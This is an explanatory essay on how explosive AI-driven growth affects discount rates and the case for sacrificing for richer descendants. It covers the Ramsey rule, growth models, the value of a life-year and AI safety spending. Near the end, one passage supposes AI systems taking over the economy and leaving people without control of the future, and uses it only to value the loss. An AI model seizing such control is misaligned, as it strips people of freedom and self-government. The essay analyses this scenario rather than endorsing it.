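# Explosive AI-driven growth and the case against sacrificing for richer descendants

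## How discounting works and what explosive growth does to it

Discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it arrives. Governments do it when they decide whether to build a dam or cut pollution, because the costs fall now and many of the benefits go to people decades away. The usual formula discounts a little for lateness itself and more for wealth, because later generations have tended to be richer and an extra dollar does less for them. At the growth rates of the past century and a half, the formula gives moderate discount rates. Some economists and AI researchers now think that artificial intelligence could bring explosive growth, meaning ten percent a year or more, sustained for years. People a few decades from now would then be many times richer than people today, and the same formula would give their extra consumption almost no weight. This would seem to imply that people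 today shouldn't give up much for them, whether the money goes to roads, a stable climate or making AI safe.

### The Ramsey rule

A medical student lives on 20,000 dollars a year and expects to live on 80,000 as a doctor in ten years. She cannot borrow. An aunt offers her either 100 dollars today or a larger sum in ten years. How much larger should it be?

She may care slightly less about her life in ten years than about her life now, simply because it is further off. She will also be four times richer, so 100 dollars that she would spend on a week or two of groceries today would then go on one good dinner. Economists measure these two effects separately. Pure time preference, written ρ (rho), is the yearly rate at which wellbeing itself counts for less because it comes later. The elasticity of marginal utility, written η (eta), is the percentage by which the value of an extra unit of consumption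 falls when consumption rises by one percent. With ρ at 1% and η at 1.5, a ten-year delay takes about a tenth off the value of the gift. The fourfold rise in her spending cuts what remains to an eighth, since 4 to the power 1.5 is 8. She should therefore ask for about 880 dollars in ten years in place of 100 dollars today, nearly all of the difference being due to her greater wealth.

For a whole society the reasoning is the same. The standard utility function, which turns consumption per person c into wellbeing, is

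u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η)

or the logarithm of c when η equals 1. Its slope is marginal utility, the wellbeing that one more unit of consumption adds:

u′(c) = c^(−η)

A one percent rise in c lowers this slope by η percent, for rich and poor alike. Economists assume a constant η largely because it keeps the algebra simple.

Now add up wellbeing across time, shrinking it by the factor e^(−ρt) for a date t years away. An extra unit of consumption at that date adds e^(−ρt) × cₜ^(−η) to the total, while an extra unit today adds c₀^(−η). Dividing the future gain by the present one gives the value today of a unit that arrives at date t:

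e^(−ρt) × (cₜ/c₀)^(−η)

The factor on the left is the reduction for lateness and the factor on the right is the reduction for wealth. If consumption per person grows steadily at rate g, then cₜ/c₀ equals e^(gt) and the product becomes e^(−(ρ+ηg)t). The value of a future unit therefore falls every year at the rate

r = ρ + ηg

This r is the consumption discount rate, and the equation is the Ramsey rule, named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who published a theory of saving in 1928. Beard and Kaczmarek note in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* that the formula does not appear in Ramsey's paper.

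Ramsey thought that ρ should ideally be zero and called it "ethically indefensible" to discount wellbeing merely because it comes later. He kept the term because real savers seem impatient. Economists still disagree about ρ. Some infer it from how savers behave, and others defend it on moral grounds. According to Beard and Kaczmarek, Nicholas Stern allows only 0.1% a year, to cover the chance that humanity dies out before the benefit arrives.

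### A dollar in fifty years

The table below keeps ρ at 1% and η at 1.5 and changes only the growth rate.

| Growth per person (g) | Consumption discount rate (r) | People in 50 years are richer by a factor of | Reduction for lateness | Reduction for wealth | Value today of one dollar in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 2.7 | × 0.61 | × 0.22 | 0.14 dollars |
| 10% | 16% | 148 | × 0.61 | × 0.00055 | 0.0003 dollars |
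| 30% | 46% | 3.3 million | × 0.61 | × 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ dollars |

Growth compounds continuously here. Yearly compounding would make the last figure about 17 times larger, which changes nothing of substance.

If growth is 2%, sacrificing one dollar today is worthwhile only if it yields at least about 7 dollars in fifty years. The required yield rises to about 3,000 dollars at 10% growth and about 10 billion dollars at 30%.

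The debate over pure time preference matters little when growth is this fast. ρ accounts for one of the four percentage points in the discount rate at 2% growth, but only one of sixteen at 10%. Setting ρ to zero at 10% growth, as Ramsey wanted, raises the value of the future dollar only from 0.0003 to about 0.0006. So believing it is wrong to care less about people because they are born later adds very little to the case for sacrificing for them. The choice of η, on which economists disagree, matters far more. At 10% growth, lowering η from 1.5 to 1 makes the future dollar worth twelve times as much.

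### Small changes and large ones

The derivation used the slope of the utility function at the level of consumption people would have anyway. That slope gives a good estimate of how much a small change in consumption affects utility, but a poor estimate for a large change.

In the table's 10% row, people in fifty years consume 148 times as much as today. If a disaster then destroys 99% of their consumption for one year, they are still about one and a half times as rich as people are now. Multiplying the lost dollars by the table's 0.0003 puts the damage at 5% of one year's present consumption. This is far too low because it treats every lost dollar like the first ones lost, which paid for luxuries that hardly mattered, when the last ones mattered nearly as much as a dollar does today. Adding up the wellbeing lost with each dollar, then discounting the total for the fifty-year delay, gives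 damage worth about 90% of a year's present consumption, 18 times the first estimate.

Losing the whole path is even further from the small changes the Ramsey rule is meant for. The wealth term applies to dollars. A given loss of wellbeing is discounted only at ρ, which multiplies it by 0.61 over fifty years, however fast the economy grows. The Ramsey rule also doesn't measure how good it is to be alive. Adding a constant to u(c) to represent that doesn't change the slope u′(c), so it doesn't change the discount rate. Two people can therefore agree on ρ, η and g and still disagree enormously about how bad it would be for the path to end.

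Beard and Kaczmarek make a similar distinction between extinction risks. A background risk that present choices cannot affect belongs in ρ, because it lowers the odds that anyone will be around to benefit, but a risk that depends on the decision at hand does not. Following the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, they hold that decision-makers should weigh such a risk by all the wellbeing that extinction would prevent. Decision-makers can therefore use the rule to value a fund that makes the people of 2076 slightly richer, but not a change in the odds that anyone will be alive then.

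### Why growth might explode

Human labour has so far held growth back. A firm that keeps buying machines runs short of people to work with them, and each further machine adds less. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, ask what happens if machines can do all the work, including the work of building machines. In the simplest case output is

Y = AK + BL

where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are their productivities. A now has a concrete meaning: the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. Even if A never improves, the machines multiply exponentially. If A does improve, growth itself speeds up, so that the robots double in number one year and triple the next. People might save less as they got richer, but with any constant η the fall in saving would be too slow to stop the acceleration.

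The obvious objection to explosive growth is that natural resources are limited. Trammell and Korinek reply that resources earn less than 5% of income and that humanity uses energy at under one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth. In their version with a fixed supply of land, growth can still be explosive, but it does not accelerate forever. Its long-run rate equals the rate of technical progress divided by one minus capital's share of income. With technical progress of 1% a year, the economy grows 1.5% a year if capital earns a third of income, roughly as it does now, and 20% a year if full automation has raised capital's share to 95%.

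They are less sure about automating research alone, which could speed growth up or leave it bounded. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, are more bullish. In their models, better technology in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. When they simulate full automation of software research and just 5% automation elsewhere, the model reaches a singularity, where output becomes infinite, within six years. The infinity should not be taken literally. The speed also depends on how well research can be divided among many workers at once, and standard models assume there is no limit. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* rejects that assumption and still finds a technological explosion probable, though perhaps later. Physical expansion would probably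 start slowly too, since *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that people would have to help build the first general-purpose robots.

### Why bottlenecks might hold it back

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, start from the idea of weak links. Production takes many different tasks, and having plenty of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. When it is below 1, even an infinite supply of some tasks leaves total output finite. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so if σ is one half, making all the tasks that software now performs infinitely productive would raise output by only about 2%. Doing the same for all cognitive labour, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by 18% at their preferred σ of 0.3. But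 that result is sensitive to σ, and at 0.75 output would more than triple.

They then simulate a full model in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. If machines keep improving at the pace seen across American private business, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030, comes close to 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060. If even a few percent of essential tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which the model sets at 0.5% a year.

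One of Jones and Tonetti's inputs is shakier than their equations make it look, because they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in which years, a step they call "heroic". A larger issue is whether the past pace of automation is any guide to the future. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the gap between the two camps to weak links. Their equations are closer than their forecasts. Jones and Tonetti's own model produces explosive growth once machines can do every task, and Trammell and Korinek get no explosion while labour remains a bottleneck. The camps disagree about how soon machines will be able to do the last hard tasks, if ever. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because he thinks automation will come earlier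 than Jones allows. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay *Situational Awareness* is one of the scenarios in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), thinks growth at that rate is possible by the end of this decade.

### Growth in late 2026

Official forecasts do not predict explosive growth. On 4 December 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, projected world growth of 3.2% for 2026 and 3.3% for each of the next two years, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). These figures are for total output, so growth per person, the g in the Ramsey rule, is lower. The OECD thinks AI could add between 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points to yearly productivity growth if its use spreads and deepens. Academic economists' estimates for the next decade are in a similar range. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's figure of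 less than 0.1 points a year and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel with a figure of 0.7.

US output grew at an annualised 4.3% between July and September 2026, up from 2.2% in the previous quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment, driven by the AI buildout and software. An annualised rate is how much output would grow in a year if every quarter matched that one, and the three quarters before it were slower. Growth was 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, and 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026 in the bureau's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), before later revisions. The four quarters average about 2.2%, close to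 the roughly 2% a year at which the American economy has grown for 150 years, according to Jones in *AI and Our Economic Future*.

This is some evidence against the fast version of Jones and Tonetti's model, in which growth should already be above 4%, but it is weak evidence about the 2030s. If weak links limit output, growth stays ordinary until machines have taken over nearly all tasks, and the OECD found that fewer than one person in ten uses AI at work every day. Output figures may also be misleading. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that self-replicating robots could make prosperity explode without an explosion in GDP, or the reverse, because GDP reduces a changing mix of goods to one number.

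Nobody can put a single g into the Ramsey rule with much confidence, and the discount rate depends heavily on how one handles that uncertainty. The correct method is to average what a future dollar is worth today under each growth scenario. Suppose that fifty years of 2% growth and fifty years of 30% growth are equally likely. A dollar fifty years from now is worth $0.14 today in the first scenario and almost nothing in the second, so the average is $0.07, the same as discounting at a steady 5.4%. Averaging the growth rates instead gives 16% growth, a discount rate of 25% and a value of $0.000004, which is wrong because neither scenario has 16% growth. An even chance of explosive growth therefore only halves the value of a gift that reaches people in both scenarios. The extreme discounts apply to gifts that pay off only if growth explodes, and much of the benefit of AI safety spending presumably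 comes in that scenario.

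## The argument that sacrifice now is a gift from the poor to the rich

Anyone who expects explosive growth can turn the Ramsey rule into an argument against giving things up for later generations:

1. The more a person already consumes, the less an extra dollar of consumption adds to that person's wellbeing.
2. If growth explodes, people a few decades from now will consume many times as much as people today, whether or not people today make sacrifices for them.
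3. A sacrifice for the sake of later consumption takes dollars from people today and gives dollars, usually more of them, to those richer people.
4. Taking from the poorer to give to the richer does good overall only if the richer gain enough extra dollars to make up for how little each one does for them.
5. When the gap in wealth is as large as explosive growth would make it, few sacrifices yield that many dollars.

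So people today should give up very little to raise their descendants' consumption. The American economist William Baumol made the same argument about ordinary growth in 1968, calling redistribution to richer descendants "a Robin Hood activity stood on his head".

### What a dollar would have to yield

After fifty years of 10% growth, descendants are about 148 times richer than people today. With η at 1.5, an extra dollar does them about 1,800 (148^1.5) times less good than it would do someone today. A dollar given up now must therefore bring them about 1,800 dollars to break even. The earlier figure of about 3,000 was higher because it included a ρ of 1% for impatience, whereas this one sets ρ to zero.

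A project has to return 15% a year to turn one dollar into 1,800 in fifty years. This calculation does not show whether capital would earn that much in an exploding economy.

The figure of 1,800 holds only for small changes, as *What is the correct intergenerational discount rate?* also notes of the Ramsey rule in general. For larger changes, the argument is stronger. Suppose someone lives on 20,000 dollars a year and their descendant lives on about 3 million. If the ancestor gives up 2,000 dollars, the simple calculation puts the break-even gift at 3.6 million. But a gift that size more than doubles the descendant's spending, and the later dollars do less good than the first, so the true figure is about 23 million. If the ancestor gives up more than about 2,900 dollars, no gift to the descendant can make up for the loss. Wellbeing has a ceiling when η is above 1, and the descendant is already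 so close to it that a year of unlimited spending would add less than the ancestor lost. All of this assumes that η stays at 1.5 however rich people get.

### From Ramsey to Schelling

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, already distinguished discounting money from discounting wellbeing, but he did not conclude that people should save little. Under his rule, a nation should save until it reached or approached "Bliss", his name for the highest level of enjoyment it could obtain. In his illustration, a family with 500 pounds a year should save about 300 of them, which he admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest. If η is constant and ρ is zero, his formula implies that society should save a fraction 1/η of its income from capital, or two thirds when η is 1.5. Later generations are richer in his model too, but their extra wealth comes from earlier generations'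 saving. He left out inventions that would arrive anyway, which he thought would have two opposite effects. They make income easier to produce, so saving is less urgent, but they also create new needs that savings can help to satisfy. The argument from explosive growth relies on the first effect and leaves out the second.

In *Discounting for climate change*, Greaves reports that Kenneth Arrow also calculated that a zero rate of pure time preference (ρ) could require people to save more than two thirds of their income. Arrow took this as a reason to allow a positive rate. Greaves points out that his complaint is more compelling than the familiar complaint that utilitarianism asks too much of the rich, because here the sacrifice is for people who are already richer than those making it. She also mentions that technical progress might raise growth so far that the best saving rate is no longer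 excessive, even with ρ at zero.

The growth economist Robert Solow distinguished Ramsey's two kinds of discounting in a 1974 lecture on natural resources. He thought society should weigh wellbeing equally at every date but could discount future consumption if it expected the future to be richer.

William Nordhaus built this kind of discounting into climate economics. In a 2008 book he set ρ at 1%, η at 2 and g at 2%, for a discount rate of 5%. Growth accounted for four of those five percentage points. Nicholas Stern's review of climate policy for the British government used a rate of 1.4%, and Greaves attributes almost all of their disagreement about how far to cut emissions to that difference. Nordhaus described η as measuring aversion to inequality between generations. In an exchange quoted by Beard and Kaczmarek, Stern and his colleague Chris Taylor replied that this view commits him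 to a great deal of redistribution today. If η is 3, a transfer to someone with a fifth of the giver's resources does good even if more than 99% of the money is lost. At the η of 1.5 used here, 91% could be lost.

Stern and Taylor reply that people who won't pay for richer descendants on these grounds have the same grounds for paying a lot to the poor alive now. This doesn't refute the premises, but it makes them more demanding to accept. Thomas Schelling, an economist who began writing on climate change in the 1980s, had already drawn this conclusion. *The neglected contributions of Thomas C. Schelling to the economics of climate* (Tol, 2026) collects his remarks. Schelling thought anyone responsible for Bangladesh would rather have money for development now than a milder climate in a hundred years. He found it strange that rich countries might give up a percent or two of their income for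 future Indians and Chinese but not a tenth of that for living ones.

Schelling (2000) only partly supports this argument. *Intergenerational and International Discounting* describes climate spending as a transfer from richer people to poorer ones, because rich countries pay and the descendants of today's poor benefit. Schelling objects that aid could instead reach "the very poor rather than their much-better-off descendants". Explosive growth would eventually reverse the direction of the transfer if it spread worldwide. A country that now consumes a twentieth as much per person as the United States would take about 150 years to reach today's American level at 2% growth, but only about 30 years at 10%. After that, even the descendants of the poor would be richer than the Americans paying now.

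Schelling also conjectured that development aid might protect poor countries from climate damage better than emission cuts do. According to Tol, the few studies that compare the two favour aid in some countries but not in others. But these studies treat aid as an untargeted transfer of income, so they leave out some of the most effective kinds. In Bangladesh, warning systems and storm shelters partly funded by foreign donors cut the death toll of a major storm or flood from hundreds of thousands to hundreds.

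### The same conclusion from three moral theories

The 1,800-dollar figure assumes utilitarianism, which adds up wellbeing and gives everyone's equal weight. Prioritarians think a gain in wellbeing matters more the worse off the person who receives it. They accept that a dollar adds 1,800 times less to the descendant's wellbeing, and they also give that wellbeing less weight. If they give it a quarter of the weight, the break-even figure becomes 7,200 dollars. Greaves shows that in a simple version of prioritarianism, the Ramsey rule still holds with a more sharply curved function in place of u(c), which amounts to a higher η.

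Egalitarians care about the gap between people. One measure that Greaves sketches multiplies total wellbeing by 1 − G, where G is the Gini coefficient, a number that is zero when everyone is equally well off and rises with inequality. For two generations of equal size, with wellbeing u₁ in the poorer and u₂ in the richer, the measure is proportional to

1.5u₁ + 0.5u₂

Wellbeing in the poorer generation therefore counts three times as much, and the break-even figure rises to about 5,400 dollars. This holds only if inequality between generations matters, so an egalitarian who compares only people alive at the same time has no extra reason to favour the present.

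None of these theories gives less weight to people merely because they live later. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, observes that distributive justice can favour people nearer in time only to the extent that later people are better off. For the same reason, Cowen, in *Caring about the Distant Future*, would put explicit weights on wealth instead of building them into the discount rate.

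The philosopher Derek Parfit objected that some future people may be no better off than people today, and that it is wrong to discount their wellbeing because their contemporaries are rich. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that those rich contemporaries should be the ones to help. A Victorian who made sacrifices for the poor of the twenty-first century would have carried a heavy burden, whereas a present-day billionaire could provide the same help and remain extremely well off. This is a good answer about who ought to pay, but not about what people today should do if they expect the future rich to refuse. Greaves adds that the relevant comparison is between the people who pay and the people who benefit, rather than between the averages of their generations. If the payers are among the richest people alive and the beneficiaries are among the poorest of a later generation, the beneficiaries may be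 only slightly richer than the payers or even poorer, and the appropriate discount rate falls or turns negative.

### Why it matters whether η is above one

So far the benefit has been a fixed number of dollars, but many benefits grow with the economy. A policy that prevents a 1% loss of income saves far more dollars in a society that is 148 times richer, and the extra dollars could make up for the lower value of each dollar.

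Suppose a benefit equals a fixed share s of consumption per person at date t. Its size is s × c₀ × e^(gt). The Ramsey rule multiplies this by e^(−(ρ+ηg)t), which gives a present value of

s × c₀ × e^(((1−η)g − ρ)t)

The present value therefore changes at (1 − η)g − ρ a year. Faster growth shrinks the benefit when η is above 1, because a dollar loses value faster than incomes rise, and increases it when η is below 1. When η is 1, the two effects cancel and growth has no effect on the benefit. The table gives the value of 1% of people's consumption in fifty years, as a percentage of consumption today, with ρ at zero.

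| η | 2% growth | 10% growth | 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 12% | 1,800% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 0.6% | 0.08% | 0.0006% |

Nordhaus's climate model, according to Tol, assumes that a given amount of warming costs the same share of income however rich a country becomes. Nordhaus and Stern weight such losses very differently. With Nordhaus's parameters, the weight falls by 3% a year, so a 1% loss a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as a 1% loss today. With Stern's, it falls by only 0.1% a year, and the later loss still counts 90% as much. Under explosive growth of 10% a year, Nordhaus's weight would fall by 11% a year, to about 1/60,000 after a century, while Stern's would still be 90% because his η is 1.

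Rich societies may also suffer smaller percentage losses, since they depend less on farming and can afford better protection. Tol uses an estimate in which a 1% rise in income cuts the percentage damage by 0.36%. If that held for a 148-fold rise in income, the percentage damage would fall to a sixth of its original level. This is a bold extrapolation from data on natural disasters, and other economists argue that growth makes societies more vulnerable.

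All these cases fit one formula. If a benefit grows in proportion to consumption raised to the power k, its present value changes at a rate of (k − η)g − ρ a year. For a fixed sum of money k is 0, and for a fixed share of income it is 1. If k is greater than η, faster growth makes the sacrifice more worthwhile.

### Applications to AI

Economists developed this argument for growth of around 2% a year, and published versions that explicitly address AI-driven growth seem to be rare. The best known concerns private saving. In January 2026 Elon Musk told podcast listeners not to worry about saving for retirement in ten or twenty years, because "It won't matter". Fortune (2026) reports that he expects AI and robotics to end scarcity. His advice treats retirement saving as a gift from a poorer self to a richer one. Schrager (2026), in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, replied that AI cannot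 suspend the basic laws of economics, although she is optimistic about the technology and has invested in it through an index fund.

Musk's advice not to save is sound only for people who will themselves get richer, and a high average growth rate doesn't guarantee that everyone will. If machines did nearly all the work, wages could fall while the owners of capital prospered, and a worker who had followed the advice would own no capital. Savings are also worth most if the boom never comes. Unequal gains are less of a problem for a whole society, since a government can tax the owners and support everyone else, but it has to choose to do so.

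### Which sacrifices the argument covers

The argument applies most clearly to ordinary saving. If a government taxes people today to build up a fund for the citizens of 2076, the fund only lets those citizens buy more, and each dollar has to grow to about 1,800 dollars to justify the sacrifice. Paying down public debt is similar when the interest rate is fixed. A dollar borrowed for fifty years at 4% leaves a bill of about 7 dollars, which people 148 times richer would hardly notice. The argument is weaker if the government has to keep refinancing at rates that rise with growth, because the debt may then grow faster than the economy. Using less copper or timber today to leave more for later is also hard to justify, provided that later generations can make substitutes cheaply.

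Long-lived infrastructure does somewhat better. A railway's benefits tend to grow with traffic and with the value of passengers' time, so k may be close to 1. At 10% growth and an η of 1.5, such a benefit keeps 8% of its weight after fifty years, while a fixed sum of money keeps 0.06%. But an economy growing this fast may well make the railway obsolete long before then.

The argument is weaker for things that money can't replace. Future people may have plenty of manufactured goods but fewer wild places and a less pleasant climate. Greaves explains that an improvement to their environment could then be worth more than the same improvement today, even though they are better off overall. Analysts miss this if they ask people today what a forest is worth and discount the answer like any other sum of money. They should first estimate what the forest will be worth to the people who will have it,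 then discount that value. If that value rises in proportion to income, the forest is in the same position as the railway. If it rises faster than income to the power 1.5, explosive growth strengthens the case for conservation.

Irreversibility alone does not exempt a loss from the argument. Tol grants that it can change the best path for emissions when people are uncertain and expect to learn more. But he denies that it gives any generation a special moral claim, and points out that poverty traps are irreversible too.

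Spending on AI safety is the most disputed case. Some of it would spare rich descendants a modest financial loss, for example by making automated factories fail less often, and the argument applies to this as it does to ordinary saving. Spending that lowers the risk of extinction is different, because it makes it more likely that there will be descendants at all, and it may also save the lives of the people who pay for it.

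## The reply that survival is not a gift of consumption

The argument so far is about the value of a little more money to rich descendants. In *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord objects that preventing extinction lets people live, rather than making them slightly richer. Extra money does less for people who already have plenty, but Ord sees no reason why being alive should be worth less to them. For extinction, he would therefore set the wealth term ηg to zero and discount at ρ alone. If anything, he thinks, rich people have more to lose.

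An economist could object that people trade money against the risk of death whenever they pay extra for a safer car or take a dangerous job for higher wages. A year of life therefore has a price in dollars, and the Ramsey rule is meant for dollars, so a discount rate of 16% or more should apply to that price. It should, but the right price is the one that the rich descendants themselves would pay, and that price grows about as fast as the wealth term discounts it.

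### Pricing a year of life

The standard utility function can't price a life. When η is above 1, it gives a negative number at every level of consumption, so if being dead counts as zero, everyone would be better off dead. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, fixes this by adding a constant, ū:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−η) / (1−η)

The constant doesn't affect the discount rate, but when η is above 1, it caps the wellbeing anyone can get from a year of life.

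A year of life brings u(c) and an extra unit of consumption brings u′(c). The year is therefore worth as much as

V(c) = u(c) / u′(c)

units of consumption. Few people could hand over such a sum, which is usually several times what they consume in a year. It is the rate at which they trade small amounts of money against small risks. Jones takes the average American to consume about 40,000 dollars a year and to value a year of life at about 250,000, roughly six times as much. He gets the second figure from the value of a statistical life, which is what people pay for a small cut in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, he puts this at 10 million dollars. Someone with these values would pay about 250 dollars to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a year.

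Now take a year of life at a later date t. Its price then is V(cₜ), and the Ramsey rule values each unit of that price at e^(−ρt) × u′(cₜ)/u′(c₀) today. Multiplying the two gives

u(cₜ)/u′(cₜ) × e^(−ρt) × u′(cₜ)/u′(c₀) = e^(−ρt) × u(cₜ)/u′(c₀)

The descendants' marginal utility, u′(cₜ), cancels out. Their wealth lowers the value of each of their dollars, but it raises the number of dollars they would give up for a given amount of wellbeing by the same factor. This leaves the wellbeing in the year, discounted for delay and converted into today's money. The result holds for any η, provided the same utility function sets both the price and the discount rate.

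The growth rates tell the same story. Write v for the price of a life-year divided by yearly consumption, which is 6 for Jones's average American. The price then rises each year at

ηg + g/v

The first part arises because extra money matters less as people get richer, and the second because a year of life is slightly better when people are richer. As people get richer, v becomes very large, the second part fades, and the price rises at ηg. Discounted at ρ + ηg, its present value then falls at ρ a year. In the earlier formula, where benefits grow with consumption to the power k, k for a year of life starts a little above η and falls towards it.

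### A descendant 148 times richer

Set η at 2, ρ at 1% and today's consumption at 1. If a life-year is worth 6 today, ū must be 7, and the two functions become

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

V(c) = 7c² − c

After fifty years of 10% growth, a descendant consumes 148 units a year and values a year of life at about 153,000 units, or around $6 billion at Jones's $40,000 per unit. The consumption discount rate is 21%, so a unit then is worth about 1/36,000 of a unit today. The present value of the descendant's year is therefore about 4.2 units, or $170,000. If the descendant were no richer than people today, the present value would be 3.6 units, or $146,000.

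So the very high discount rate barely reduces the value of a future year of life, as long as the analyst uses the correct price. Discounting today's price of 6 units at 21% would instead value the same year at less than 7 dollars. Anyone who thinks explosive growth makes future deaths unimportant is probably making some version of this mistake.

Ord is also right that richer people have more to lose, but when η is 2 the difference is small. A 148-fold rise in consumption adds only a sixth to the value of a life-year, because wellbeing is already at 6 today and can never pass 7. The table below shows how this increase depends on η, with ū adjusted so that a life-year today is worth 6 units at every η.

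| η | Price of a life-year in 50 years | Its value today | Added by wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 6.7 | 83% |
| 1.5 | 14,000 | 4.8 | 31% |
| 2 | 153,000 | 4.2 | 17% |
| 3 | 21 million | 3.9 | 8% |

The prices differ by a factor of more than 10,000, while the present values differ by a factor of less than two.

Some of these prices imply that descendants would be very cautious. With η at 2, the average American today would give up 0.06% of a year's consumption to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of losing the year, while a person 148 times richer would give up about 9%. Whether people become that cautious as they get richer is an empirical question. If they don't, the most likely explanation within this model is that η is lower. A lower η would reduce both the price and the discount rate, and lives would still be discounted at roughly ρ.

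The function is also unreliable for people much poorer than the average American. At a quarter of the average American's consumption, a year of life brings 3 units of wellbeing, so growth can more than double its value. Below a seventh, or about 5,700 dollars a year, the figure turns negative, which would mean that life isn't worth living for the billions of people who live on less than that, and they would disagree.

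### How the British Treasury discounts lives

The British government already does something close to what Ord proposes. In its *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026), HM Treasury tells officials to discount most costs and benefits at 3.5% a year for the first thirty years, but effects on life and health at only 1.5%. The Treasury leaves the wealth effect out of the lower rate because an additional year of life won't bring less wellbeing as incomes rise. Under the guidance, a life saved fifty years from now gets half the weight of one saved today, while a sum of money gets a fifth of its present weight.

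In June 2026 Freeman and Groom, two economists who had reviewed the discounting rules for the Treasury, recommended abolishing the separate rate for health (*Green Book Discount Rate Review*). Officials would instead let the money value of a healthy year rise over time and discount it like everything else. If the value rises at ηg, which is 2% a year with the Treasury's current figures, the present value hardly changes, because the rise largely offsets the discounting, as in the derivation above.

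The two procedures could easily give very different results if growth exploded. Suppose growth rose to 10% and officials raised the discount rate to match, but went on raising the value of a healthy year by only 2% annually. With the Treasury's η of 1, a year of life fifty years away would get less than a fiftieth of its proper weight. Freeman and Groom's expert panels worried about a milder form of this problem, in which nobody had worked out how fast such values should rise and officials applied one discount rate to badly priced benefits.

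Freeman and Groom also warn that the cancellation may not be exact in practice. It is exact if an extra year of health adds the same wellbeing at every income, but that may not be true. They want the Treasury to measure how willingness to pay for health changes with income.

### Why pure time preference now matters most

Under fast growth ρ hardly matters when the benefit is money, but for survival it is nearly the whole discount rate.

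Suppose some danger could kill everyone fifty years from now, and that without it the population would stay constant and keep growing richer by 10% a year. With η at 2 and ρ at 1%, the wellbeing lost from that date on is worth about 425 years of present consumption per person. Cutting the chance of the disaster by one in 10,000 would then justify giving up about 4% of one year's consumption now. If growth were 2%, the loss would still be 417 years. But lowering ρ to 0.1%, Stern's figure, raises it to about 6,700 years. Ord observes in *Robust Longterm Comparisons* that comparisons between permanent effects are usually extremely sensitive to pure time preference.

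Ord himself rejects pure time preference and would discount only for the chance that some other catastrophe ends humanity first. This background risk can matter as much as pure time preference. If it stays at 1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting another century, and preventing one particular disaster adds only a hundred years on average. At 0.01% a year, it adds 10,000. Someone who thinks the two rates equally likely should expect about 5,000 more years, almost entirely because of the lower rate.

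The Treasury's 1.5% discount rate for lives includes one percentage point for "catastrophic risk", but that isn't an official estimate of extinction risk. Freeman and Groom trace it to four older studies that the Treasury relied on in 2003. Three used the risk that an individual dies, including an average death rate of 1.18% for 1975, and only the fourth concerned the end of humanity. Individual death rates don't show how long a society will last, since new people replace the dead. Freeman and Groom would keep the 1% but treat it as a premium for the riskiness of public projects, which gives no reason to discount human survival by the same amount.

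### Disasters that leave survivors

The reply works best for extinction. Many disasters also make survivors poorer, and the wealth term still applies to that part of the harm.

A disaster might kill a tenth of the population and halve everyone else's consumption. At today's American incomes, with η at 2, the deaths would reduce wellbeing in the first year by 0.6 units per person, and the lost consumption would reduce it by 0.9. If people were 148 times richer, the deaths would reduce it by 0.7 and the lost consumption by less than 0.01. An AI safety programme for a very rich society should therefore concentrate on threats to life and give little attention to ordinary economic losses.

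Cases in which everyone survives but loses control of the future are harder. Suppose AI systems took over the economy of these rich descendants and left people with today's American living standards. Consumption would fall by more than 99%, but the loss of wellbeing would be only a seventh as large as the loss from extinction. It would still be huge if it lasted forever. This calculation leaves out the loss of freedom and self-government, which many people would consider the worst part of such a takeover, and the Ramsey rule provides no way to value it.

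In cases like these, estimating wellbeing directly is safer than starting from dollars and a discount rate. Freeman and Groom also recommend direct estimates for the largest public projects and for effects more than 125 years away.

### Whether people who are never born lose anything

V(c) measures what living people would give up to avoid dying. Most people who would be alive in 2076 have not been born yet, and extinction before then would prevent them from existing. Applying V(c) to them assumes that never living is as great a loss as dying. The derivation doesn't establish this, because it only shows how to discount a life once one has decided that the life counts.

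People who hold a person-affecting view deny that it does. They think an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and someone who never exists isn't worse off. On this view, adding a happy person to the world is neither good nor bad. The great majority of the 425 years in the example above belong to people not yet born, so those years would drop out of the calculation.

Jones's model does not capture this distinction. It treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equal to a one-in-ten chance of extinction, because each person faces the same risk in both cases. He notes that many people see the two as different. One reason is that if a tenth of the population dies, the survivors can have children and rebuild, so later generations still exist.

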